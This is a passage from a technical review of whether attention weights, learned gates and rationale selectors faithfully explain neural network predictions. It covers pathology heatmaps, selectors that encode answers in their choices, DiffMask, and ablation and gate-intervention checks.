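The maps work best where a model must find the evidence to succeed. In Chraki and colleagues' tests on CAMELYON16, where tumours often fill only a small part of the slide, standard attention scored 93.2 out of 100 at picking out tumour patches, and CLAM scored 94.4. The next table compares whole-slide AUCs for their standard attention model and one that averages all patches equally.

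| Task | Equal weights | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Find metastases in lymph nodes (CAMELYON16) | 62.5 | 98.7 |
| Distinguish two types of breast cancer | 93.2 | 95.3 |
| Distinguish two types of lung cancer | 96.9 | 97.6 |
| Predict a TP53 gene mutation in lung cancer | 74.5 | 74.0 |

Equal weights fail on CAMELYON16 because they dilute a few tumour patches with thousands of healthy ones. To predict well there, the model must give the tumour patches more weight, so it makes sense that the heatmap shows them. On the two lung cancer tasks, learned attention hardly improves predictions, if at all, so training puts much less pressure on it to highlight the right patches.

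The TP53 result is the most worrying for medical research. Researchers most want a heatmap when no one knows what a mutation looks like under the microscope, but in that case they have no outline to check it against. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard for text classifiers, there is no reason to treat a model's attention as an explanation if the model does equally well with equal weights. Chen and Xu's gene-based risk score raises the same concern, and comparing their model with an equal-weight version would be an easy first check.

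How well attention maps mark the evidence also depends on the model's architecture. TransMIL, a transformer that lets patches exchange information before it classifies the slide, had an AUC of 99.9 on CAMELYON16 but scored only 28.2 at picking out tumour patches. As in text classifiers, this exchange makes attention harder to interpret. TransMIL also approximates attention, which may make its maps worse. Standard gated attention avoids the exchange between patches if the image network encodes each patch separately.

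A heatmap can match a pathologist's outline without faithfully showing what the model based its decision on. For example, the model could attend to the tumour but base its decision partly on staining differences that happen to occur in the same patches. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, write that the validity of these heatmaps "has barely been investigated". *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) is one recent attempt to make such findings more statistically rigorous.

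### Current advice for pathology

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review more than 100 studies and recommend attention maps only as a quick check that a model focuses on relevant tissue and not on pen marks, folds or scanner artefacts. They want researchers to alter a region and measure the effect before claiming that it drove a prediction. The alteration should look realistic, such as blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because a black square can itself confuse the model. In multiple instance learning, researchers can more simply leave the patch out of the bag, though the softmax will then redistribute its attention among the remaining patches.

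Innani and colleagues also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, and describing where their results differ. Maps should stay consistent across hospitals, scanners and stains, but studies rarely test this. The researchers suggest a heatmap may be enough for low-risk uses, such as sorting slides before a pathologist sees them, while high-risk uses should require several methods and tests at more than one site.

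Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered accuracy and performance on new patients essential for AI-based biomarkers but only recommended explanations. By that standard, a hospital could use clinical trials to justify using Chen and Xu's kind of model, whether or not its heatmaps are right. A researcher who uses the same heatmaps to look for new signs of disease would still need to test the highlighted regions directly.

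## Are gates more reliable when they act on single items or are trained to select evidence?

Gates on single items are easier to interpret than gates on whole heads, but experiments so far don't show that they are reliable explanations. Some models use gates that can reach exactly 0, so that a second network receives only the words the gates let through. The excluded words can still influence the answer, because the network that sets the gates also receives them.

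### Does attention favour useful items?

The case for per-item gates starts from a weakness of attention. Yu and Ha tested whether the items that ungated models attend to most help them predict correctly. For each example, they took the five items with the most attention and ran the model with all 32 combinations of keeping or removing them. To remove an item, they set its weighted value to zero without rescaling the others.

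They then computed each item's Shapley value, its average effect on the prediction when added to different combinations of the other items. Suppose the bridge model's confidence in the right date is 0.2 with neither of two passages, 0.7 with the date passage alone, 0.1 with the architect passage alone and 0.5 with both. Adding the date passage raises confidence by 0.5 or 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.45. Adding the architect passage lowers confidence by 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is −0.15.

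| Task | Rank correlation of attention and usefulness | Most-attended item is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Predict links between users and songs | 0.094 | 43.5% |
| Predict the next type of retweet event | 0.019 | 45.1% |
| Find supporting passages (HotpotQA) | −0.083 | 54.2% |
| Predict the next earthquake's location | 0.083 | 50.0% |
| Complete dated facts about world events | −0.010 | 54.4% |

Attention hardly predicted usefulness in any of the five models, and the item with the most attention made the correct prediction less likely about half the time. Keeping only the best combination of the five would have raised the HotpotQA ranking score by 0.0425. Choosing that combination requires knowing the right answer, but the gain suggests that a good gate could help.

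The near-zero correlations partly reflect the study's design. Yu and Ha compared only the five most-attended items, whose weights may be similar, so attention weights could still distinguish those five from the rest. They also used just 128 examples for each of three random seeds.

More importantly, the Shapley values measure whether an item pushed the model towards the correct answer, not how much the model relied on it. A misleading passage that causes a wrong answer has a negative Shapley value, but a faithful explanation should still give it a high score. These results therefore show that attention is a poor guide to good evidence, but they don't show whether it reflects what the model used.

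### What did the HotpotQA gates learn?

In the main HotpotQA experiment, RoBERTa reads a question and up to eight candidate sentences, and must rank the supporting sentences first. The learned gates averaged 0.89 for supporting sentences and about 0.5 for distractors. This looks like how a gate that explains the ranking should behave.

The model's task is to identify supporting sentences, and its gates are on a direct path to each sentence's score. The training data label every candidate as supporting or not. The model can reduce its training error by opening the gates for sentences labeled as supporting, so the gates learned from the same kind of labels that Yu and Ha then used to judge them. A high gate value may therefore repeat the model's answer more than it explains it.

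The gates may have learned from the labels even more directly. Yu and Ha write that they don't assign evidence labels as gate targets, but their settings for this experiment include a "weak pairwise gate-alignment auxiliary loss". The name suggests an extra training signal that pushes the gates of some candidates above those of others. If it pushes supporting sentences above distractors, the difference between their gates is to be expected.

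Two of the control models make this more likely. Yu and Ha describe one of them as ungated, but it has recorded gate values of 0.869 for supporting sentences and 0.175 for random ones. If those gates had no effect on the output, the ranking error could not have trained them, so the auxiliary loss is the obvious explanation.

The other control computes its gates from the query alone. These gates should not be able to distinguish candidates for the same query, yet they averaged 0.861 for supporting sentences and 0.416 for random ones. One possible explanation is that each candidate has its own marker in the text, whose state already contains information about the sentence when it serves as a query. If so, RoBERTa's earlier layers did much of the selection, and the gate mostly repeats their result.

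A more convincing test would be to train the gates only on answers to the questions and use the evidence labels only for evaluation. If the gates still favoured supporting sentences, they would have learned to do so because it helped the model answer.

### Did the gates improve the ranking?

As in the earlier three-seed comparison, learned gates hardly improved the ranking. Across five seeds, the mean ranking score rose from 0.9111 (standard deviation 0.0084) with gates fixed at 1 to 0.9141 (0.0045) with learned gates. Learned gates did better in four of the five seeds. When the model selected as many sentences as there were supporting ones, the share of wrong selections fell from 22.7 to 22.2 per cent.

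Even this small gain is uncertain. Yu and Ha ran a separate five-seed comparison with the attention-output and value gates of Qiu and colleagues. The score with gates fixed at 1 was again 0.9111, but the learned per-item gates scored 0.9122, a gain of 0.0011 rather than 0.0030.

| Design | Mean ranking score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9083 | 0.0087 |
| Extra path, gates fixed at 1 | 0.9111 | 0.0084 |
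| Value gates in every layer | 0.9094 | 0.0058 |
| Attention-output gates in every layer | 0.9090 | 0.0041 |
| Extra path, learned per-item gates | 0.9122 | 0.0070 |

Per-item gates beat value gates in three of five seeds and output gates in four. The average lead over value gates was 0.0028, with a standard deviation of 0.0119, so it could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of what the gates depend on, because the value and output gates act in every layer, while the per-item gates act only at the end, on an extra path to the score, and use a different learning rate.

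The earlier control with shuffled query–item pairs also provides little evidence about gates. Its gates averaged 0.9994 for both supporting and random sentences, so the model was practically ungated. Yet it scored 0.0083 lower than the model with gates fixed at 1. That difference is probably due to chance, unless shuffling disrupted something besides the gates. It is also larger than the gain from learned gates in any of the RoBERTa comparisons.

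Training the gates with the rest of the model fixed gives a cleaner comparison. In FiD, the other HotpotQA model, this raised the score from 0.6565 to 0.6570. A module of similar size that adjusted the attention scores raised it to 0.6575. On dated facts, both modules slightly lowered the score.

Yu and Ha acknowledge that, because they trained the gated and ungated models separately, their results don't isolate the causal effect of individual gate values. They did intervene on small gated models. In the HotpotQA model, removing the contributions of supporting passages lowered the ranking score by 0.0030, and removing all the other contributions raised it by 0.0034. In the model of links between users and songs, removing the items not counted as evidence made predictions worse, so this supposedly irrelevant context was useful. But removing a contribution removes the effects of attention,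 gate and value together, so it doesn't test the gate value alone.

The paper also points out that a scalar gate can't separate helpful and harmful content within one item. If a passage gives the right opening date for the bridge but also a wrong date from an early plan, the gate scales both equally. Yu and Ha add that training signals are weak and that the split between attention and gates isn't unique, which limits how well a gate value can be interpreted. The HotpotQA experiments cover only evidence selection, so they can't show whether the gates would explain a generated answer.

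### Selectors that pass on only chosen words

The gates on random distractors average 0.47, so on average nearly half of a distractor's contribution still gets through. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed a stricter design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. A selector network reads the whole text and gives each word a gate of 0 or 1. A predictor network then has to make the prediction from the chosen words, which the paper calls the rationale.

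They trained the two networks together on beer reviews, where the task was to predict ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. Training minimises

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × number of chosen words + λ₂ × number of switches between chosen and unchosen words

The first term rewards accurate predictions, the second rewards short rationales, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. Unlike Yu and Ha's gates, the selector never learns from labels that mark the relevant text, so a match between its selections and such labels is better evidence that it found the text by itself.

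A choice between 0 and 1 is hard to train because a tiny change in the selector's parameters usually leaves the choice unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. Lei and colleagues sampled selections at random and used the results to estimate how to adjust the selector. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replaced these choices with gates that can take any value from 0 to 1, including exactly 0 and 1.

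An ordinary sigmoid never quite reaches either end. Bastings and colleagues instead draw a number k between 0 and 1 from a distribution whose shape the selector controls, stretch the range and cut off the ends:

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

gate = min(1, max(0, t))

If k is 0.05, t is −0.04 and the gate is exactly 0. If k is 0.5, the gate is 0.5, and if k is 0.95, t is 1.04 and the gate is exactly 1. In the paper's illustration, the distribution gives an exact 0 about 16 per cent of the time and an exact 1 about 21 per cent of the time. The probability of an exact 0 has a simple formula, so training can adjust it smoothly towards a chosen share of selected words.

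The next table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect, according to human annotators. The methods selected 13 or 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for the other aspects.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the most attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues' selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
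| Bastings and colleagues' gates | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

Both selectors did better than attention. As with tumour outlines, though, agreement with human annotators measures plausibility.

Bastings and colleagues also replaced softmax attention with their gates in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Only 8.5 per cent of the word pairs had a gate above 0, but accuracy fell only from 86.5 to 85.5 per cent. Most of the connections in an attention map may therefore be unnecessary for a task, even when a softmax gives them all some weight.

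### What an exact zero guarantees

An exact zero gives a stronger guarantee than a very small gate:

1. The selector reads the text and sets a gate for each word.
2. The model multiplies each word's vector by its gate. With a gate of 0, the result is a vector of zeros, whatever the word was.
3. The predictor reads only these multiplied vectors.

If we keep the gates fixed and replace an unselected word with any other word, the predictor's input stays the same, and so does its prediction. A gate of 0.01 can't guarantee this, because the predictor could learn to amplify the small signal that remains.

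The guarantee also depends on gating each word before its information mixes with that of other words. In Bastings and colleagues' model, the predictor is a separate network that starts from each word's own vector. If it received the selector's hidden states instead, a neighbouring word's state could carry information about a word whose gate is closed, as in the text classifiers discussed earlier.

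A gate of exactly zero rules out any direct effect of a word on the predictor, but the word can still have an indirect effect if the gates are not kept fixed. The selector reads the word before excluding it, so replacing the word may change which other words it selects. The predictor then sees a different selection and may give a different answer.

### How a selector can smuggle the answer

Suppose the question is whether the bridge opened before 1930. The selector computes the answer from the date passage, then passes on only the ferry timetable if the answer is yes and only the architect passage if it is no. The predictor learns to output yes when it receives the timetable. Every answer can be right even though the date passage, which alone determined the answer, always has a gate of exactly 0.

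Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this behaviour in L2X, an existing selector method. When they limited the selector to one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified 96.0 per cent of the digits. One pixel can't show a digit's shape. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position.

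The training objective can even favour such codes. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on selected features uses at most one feature. The real evidence for an answer may span several words, but a code needs only one, so pushing for shorter explanations can make them less faithful.

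They also prove that selectors tend to leave out features that only determine which other features matter. Their example is a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes heart imaging relevant, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more relevant. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate scan and pass on only that scan. The predictor can then infer from the type of scan whether troponin was abnormal, so troponin is left out of the explanation. The signal-take-all rule left out the moneybag in the coin game in much the same way.

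The same problem seems to occur in text models. When *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) limited Lei and colleagues' model to very short rationales, it tended to choose colour words such as "yellow" to predict a beer's appearance rating. The paper treats this as a sign that the model was using a code, since most of these reviews begin with a colour. This is weaker evidence than the single-pixel example, because a beer's colour may really affect its rating.

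Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how a code can start even if the data contain no misleading patterns. A full stop is no evidence of whether a beer smells good. But if the selector by chance chooses full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a sign of a positive review. Choosing them in positive reviews then improves the selector's results, which strengthens the code. In one of the paper's examples, the selector chose only a full stop as evidence for a positive appearance rating.

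Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on random snippets making up 10 per cent of each review to see how easily it would learn from useless text. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58 per cent on the same snippets, so they contained little information about the rating. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had largely memorised its training examples. The experiment shows that a predictor can reward a selector for bad choices during training, but it doesn't show a working code between the two.

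### Can better training prevent the smuggling?

One test of a rationale is whether it is enough to predict the answer. This test needs a predictor that wasn't trained alongside the selector, because a pair trained together can learn a code in which selecting a full stop is enough to signal the answer. Sufficiency scores also capture how the text outside the rationale affects the model's predictions, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), so they don't simply measure how informative the rationale is.

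Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed evaluating selectors with an independent model, EVAL-X, which learns to predict labels from inputs with a random half of the features missing. Because the features are removed at random, the choice of which ones remain contains no information about the label, so EVAL-X can't learn a code based on that choice. If EVAL-X can't predict the label from the single pixel a selector chose, the selector has probably encoded the label in its choice of pixel. Their own selection method, REAL-X, trains the selector with this kind of predictor from the start.

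But an explanation can pass an independent judge's test without being faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations to encode a model's prediction by choosing words statistically associated with the predicted label. From only 10 words per film review, the judge recovered the label 83.7 per cent of the time, which was enough to pass the EVAL-X test. This works because the judge also associates those words with the label, whether or not they played any part in the original prediction. EVAL-X can still catch arbitrary codes, such as pixel positions.

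Liu and colleagues' repair instead changes the training by adding an attacker, a third network that selects words to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means positive, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The predictor learns to answer 50–50 on the attacker's selections, so training no longer rewards the code. Genuine evidence should mostly remain useful, since words of praise appear more often in positive reviews than in negative ones.

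This table compares the original design with the repaired one when each selects about 10 per cent of the text. Overlap is an F1 score for agreement with the words people marked, where 100 is perfect.

| Aspect | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repaired | Overlap, original | Overlap, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 79.7 | 82.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer: aroma | 82.9 | 86.3 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
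| Beer: palate | 84.7 | 86.6 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel: location | 97.5 | 97.5 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: service | 97.5 | 97.0 | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 96.0 | 96.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The original model predicted ratings for hotel service with 97.5 per cent accuracy, although its rationales overlapped very little with the relevant text. Accuracy is therefore almost no guide to the quality of a rationale. The repair improved the overlap in all six cases, but more than half of the words the repaired model selected for hotel service were still outside the human rationale. Liu and colleagues used only one random seed for the text experiments, so it is unclear how stable these gains are.

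The attacker's results are more direct evidence of codes. In the original beer models, it could very often find words that reversed the prediction. After the repair, it succeeded around 50 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing. This supports the claim that the repair removed patterns the attacker could exploit, but it can't rule out codes that the attacker failed to find.

An earlier repair makes the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors, so that they can't easily develop a private code. Adding the attacker to this design improved the overlap further in all six cases, though for hotel location only from 57.1 to 57.3. Stronger language models don't solve the problem by themselves, since even the combined method reached an overlap of only 33.3 to 40.5 on the beer reviews with BERT.

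### Masks for a finished model

Smuggling requires a predictor that learns the selector's code. One way to avoid this is to learn gates, or masks, for a predictor that has already been trained and to leave that predictor unchanged. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, which works this way. Its masks aren't part of the model's own computation, so DiffMask explains the model from outside.

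A small network takes the model's hidden states up to a chosen layer and selects which input words to mask. The model then runs again on the masked text. The small network is trained to mask as many words as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. The masks can reach exactly 0 through a method much like that of Bastings and colleagues.

DiffMask replaces a masked word with a learned vector b:

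new input = mask × word vector + (1 − mask) × b

A selector's predictor adapts to vectors of zeros during training, but a finished model may not have been trained on them and could process them as information. Using a learned vector b instead of zeros reduces this risk.

The method also addresses what De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest input that gives the same answer will find a single 8, but we know only in hindsight that one 8 is enough. The model must have counted both digits to solve the task, so the single 8 is a bad explanation.

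DiffMask reduces this bias by basing its explanation at each layer only on information available in the model by that point. De Cao and colleagues tested it on a network small enough to show how it solved the counting task. The network's first stage filtered out digits that weren't in the question, and its second stage counted the rest. DiffMask kept every digit before the first stage and, correctly, kept all the 8s and 1s and nothing else after it. For the hidden states between the stages, its scores matched the true explanation almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.00, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for four other methods. This is unusually good evidence of faithfulness because the right explanation was known, but it comes from a tiny network.

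On real tasks, the evidence is less direct. For a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, DiffMask removed 46.3 per cent of the input words without lowering the F1 score (38.3 per cent, compared with 37.9 before). Five runs with different seeds gave similar masks, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the input scores. This suggests that the method is stable, but it doesn't test whether retrained BERT models would get the same explanations.

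In the same BERT model, DiffMask could drop separators from the input, but their hidden states in later layers were among the most important, probably because the model collects information from the rest of the sentence in those states. A token's importance can therefore depend on the layer, so a mask of 0 on its input and 1 on its later state can both be correct.

Keeping the model fixed prevents it from learning to treat the selected words as a code for the answer, but the hidden states in its deeper layers may already contain the answer. A mask network that uses those layers can then keep whichever words are enough to reproduce it. In question answering, DiffMask removed more than 95 per cent of the words when it used the higher layers, and the model still gave its original answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The model may still have needed many of the removed words to find that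 answer.

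## How can a reading of a gate be checked?

The most direct way to check a claim about a gate is to change something and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. These checks range from a few extra runs of a trained model to training new models. The right check depends on the claim, because "the model relied on this passage" can be true when "the gate opened because of this question" is false, and vice versa.

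### Delete items and compare the rankings

Deleting the items one at a time takes one extra run per item. Suppose a model correctly answers a question from three passages, each with its own gate. The table gives invented figures for how much the log probability of the answer falls when each passage is deleted on its own.

| Passage | Gate value | Rank by gate | Drop when deleted | Rank by drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
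| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 2, 1 and 1, so the squared differences sum to 6. For n items, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5

This refutes the claim that the answer depended most on A, the passage with the most open gate. It also refutes the claim that the model ignored C, since deleting C multiplies the answer's probability by 0.61.

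A correlation of −0.5 on one question doesn't show that the model's gates are misleading in general. Three of the six possible orders of three items give a correlation of −0.5 or lower, so a random ranking would do this badly half the time. Over 200 such questions, random rankings would give an average within about 0.1 of zero, so an average of −0.5 would be strong evidence that the gates are misleading.

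The gates might also be accurate as part of the effective weights. With attention weights of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, the effective weights would be 0.045, 0.27 and 0.10, which give the same ranking of the passages as deletion. Alternatively, A and B might contain the same fact, so that either can replace the other. Deleting both would then lower the log probability by much more than 0.9, the sum of their separate drops.

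Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared each source's weight with the effect of removing it, in a language model whose layers take a softmax-weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs. In the feed-forward layers, the current block of layers had an average weight of 0.60 and the original token embedding had 0.23. Removing the current block lowered the right answer's log probability by 1.25, while removing the embedding lowered it by 6.38. The rank correlation across all four sources is still 0.8, because only the top two change places. The rank correlation can therefore be high even when the weights give a very wrong estimate of how much each source matters.

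Rankings are also limited because the largest weight can fall on the most important source even when the weights don't depend on the input's content. In Javadov's control model, the weights came from a fixed formula that ignored this content. The current block had by far the largest weight, 0.84, and removing it did by far the most damage.

### Change the gate itself

Deleting a passage removes it from every layer and lets the softmax give its attention to other passages. Changing only the gate is more precise, and it takes one run per setting. Each setting tests a different claim:

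- **Set the gate to 0.** If the model relied on what the gate let through, the answer should become less likely. If a nearly closed gate shows that the model ignored an item, nothing should change.
- **Set it to 1.** If the gate was holding back a misleading item, opening it should make the misleading answer more likely.
- **Set it to its average over many inputs.** If the gate's response to this input matters, the prediction should change.

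Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *The Gate Always Closes*, found that a gate's value can be a very poor guide to what happens when the gate is set to 0. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, an extra signal about how image regions relate to each other, controlled by a single learned gate. In one design, the gate ended training at 0.005, which looks closed, but setting it to exactly 0 raised accuracy on questions about relations from 44.0 to 50.7 per cent. In another, the gate let through about 40 per cent of the signal, but switching the signal off changed accuracy by only half a point, which could be chance.

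The gate of 0.005 had such a large effect because a later normalisation step amplified very small signals about 316 times. This is an exception to the rule that a nearly closed gate blocks its signal. Accuracy also depended on how the extra tokens were turned off. It was 50.7 per cent when the tokens contained only zeros, but 54.3 per cent when Farazi and colleagues removed them altogether.

*Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) replaced each gate's values with the average for its layer in two models whose gates respond to the input. The models kept 98.7 and 99.4 per cent of their advantage over using one average everywhere. The gates mattered mostly because layers need different amounts of signal, so it would be largely wrong to read one of these values as a response to a particular input.

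### Swap gates between inputs

A gate's average value may be one it rarely takes. Swapping gate values between inputs avoids this problem because the model produced every value used. If predictions stay the same after many swaps, the model doesn't depend on the match between gate and input, so the claim that the gate reflects this input fails.

*Architecture–Optimization Co-Design for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) ran this test on networks that solve physics equations. Swapping gates between inputs made predictions worse on all three problems, so the match between gate and input mattered there.

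Worse predictions after a swap don't reveal which property of the input the gate responds to, but carefully chosen swaps could help identify it. If a gate opens for questions about dates, swapping its values between two date questions should worsen predictions only slightly, while swapping them between a date question and a question about names should worsen them more.

### Train the model again

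A reading of a gate can be checked by retraining the model with new random seeds, though each repeat takes a full training run. If equally accurate models open their gates on different passages, the gates don't show what the task requires. Averaging the gates across models may give a more stable result, as averaging did for attention maps in multiple instance learning.

Stable gates can also be wrong. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, trained networks to infer four properties of simulated brain tissue from seven measures of its electrical signals, with a gate on each measure. They also retrained the network without each measure in turn. Leaving out total signal power hurt performance about five times as much as leaving out any other measure, but the sigmoid gates ranked it last. When each gate was multiplied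 by the size of its measure, the correlation between the gate and retraining rankings averaged −0.61 and was negative in all nine training runs. With the gates alone, it was −0.30.

This is good evidence against using gates to find out which measures contain the most useful information. It is weaker evidence about what the gated networks used, because a retrained network can learn to replace a missing measure. For example, dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both reflect how fast the signal oscillates, so removing either and retraining may barely reduce performance even if the gated network relied heavily on both. Removing a measure from the trained network without retraining would have tested what the network used more directly and with much less computation.

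The last check is to retrain the model with every gate fixed open. If the new model does equally well, the task doesn't require gating, though the original model may still depend on its gates. Deshmukh and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy with sigmoid gates (R² of 0.792) as without gates (0.791). A fair comparison changes only the gates, so Yu and Ha kept the extra attention path in their open-gate control. Otherwise, a gain from the path could have been mistaken for a gain from the gates.

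### When an intervention creates an unfamiliar state

Setting a gate by hand can put the network in a state it never reached in training. Suppose two gates were each often open during training, but never at the same time. Replacing one gate's value with its value on another input could leave both open.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping parts of internal states will eventually produce unnatural states in almost any network. They also measured these shifts away from natural states with three common methods. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the output may then change as predicted for the wrong reason.

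Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when someone changed the model's internal state. They then tried to identify which of the interventions that had produced the expected answer needed a hidden pathway.

In a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", two common measures of how far the altered state was from natural ones did worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. A much better test was to force later neurons back into their usual ranges and measure how much of the answer disappeared. This test had an AUC of at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but it was often unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

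The problem seems rare in some ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task for one method, which searches for an effective intervention while avoiding the direction that normally carries the answer. These counts could have missed hidden pathways that keep every neuron in range.

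For gates, the safest settings are probably values that the same gate takes on similar inputs.

### When later layers hide the damage

A small effect can mislead too, because later layers may make up for what an intervention removes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported this in language models, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across model sizes and families, although the later layers usually made up for only part of what was removed.

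*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 that help the model answer "Mary" when given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to about 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

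Closing a head's output gate removes the head in the same way. If the model's output hardly changes, the head may have been unimportant, or other heads may have replaced it. Gong and colleagues distinguished these cases by removing a group of heads and measuring how much more each remaining head mattered afterward. This identified the known backup heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they also froze the backup heads at their original outputs, removing the first group did much more damage. Freezing would also work in a test of gates.

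However, the backups may not switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many units that seem to compensate for a removed signal were already opposing it. Removing the signal weakens their opposition, which looks like a repair. The researchers tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values in steps, from the normal value to the value for the opposite statement.

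Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, as the theory predicts, whereas a sudden switch would have produced a bend. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal. In the GPT-2 task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that could be tested also responded roughly in a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. The theory has only been tested on these two tasks, and it doesn't cover changes beyond the natural range.

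If Ahmad and colleagues are right, setting a gate to 0, to its average or to its value on another input removes different amounts of signal, and the effects aren't directly comparable. Lowering the gate in small steps and plotting the output would be more informative than any one setting.

### Causal head gating

Another approach is to fit new gates whose only purpose is to measure an effect. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, do this for the attention heads of a finished language model:

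1. Freeze the model and put one gate on each head's output. The gate has the same value for every token and every text.
2. Fit the gates to predict the text of a chosen task as well as possible.
3. From that starting point, fit them twice more. One fit adds a small push towards 1, and the other adds a small push towards 0.
4. Compare the two results for each head.

The push matters most for heads that make no difference to the task, because their gates could otherwise stay near 1 simply because nothing moved them. The upward push produces the gate G⁺, and the downward push produces G⁻.

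| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the task | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interferes with the task | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

Nam and colleagues tested the roles in four Llama 3 models on mathematics, grammar and common-sense questions. Switching off helpful heads lowered the probability of the right text, switching off interfering heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads changed it little. The other heads kept their fitted gates during this test, so the results confirm each role only under those gates.

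The roles often changed when the researchers refitted the gates with another random seed, although the model stayed the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5 per cent of heads helped with grammar in at least one of ten fits, but only 1.4 per cent did so in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0 and 25.3 per cent. This is probably because several groups of heads are each sufficient for the task. As with the backup problem, a head that looks irrelevant in one fit may just be replaceable.

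A gate fitted to a frozen model is easier to interpret than one learned during the model's training, because the rest of the model can't adapt by enlarging a signal that the gate shrinks. If a fitted gate is near 0 despite the upward push, that means the model does better on the task without that head. A learned output gate of 0.1 may be normal for its head, because the other parameters were trained alongside it.

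But fitted gates measure only each head's average effect on a task. They don't show what the head computes or why the model gave a particular answer. DiffMask comes closer to explaining a single answer because it fits masks to the words of a particular input. Fitting extra gates on top of a model's own gates could show whether the model needs the heads that its own gates nearly close. These experiments can't test that because they use Llama 3, which has no output gates.

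### Testing patches that the model picked out

A statistical test can also give false positives when the model's attention determines what is tested. Among 10,000 healthy tissue patches, about 500 will look unusual at the 5 per cent level by chance. If attention selects exactly those patches, an ordinary test will classify many of them as abnormal.

*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* corrects for this choice. The method takes a patch with high attention, finds the most similar patches from healthy slides, and measures its distance to the most central of them. An ordinary p-value would give the probability of a distance at least this large if the two patches differed only by random noise. The corrected p-value gives this probability among only the cases in which the patch would still exceed the attention threshold and the same healthy patch would still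 be selected.

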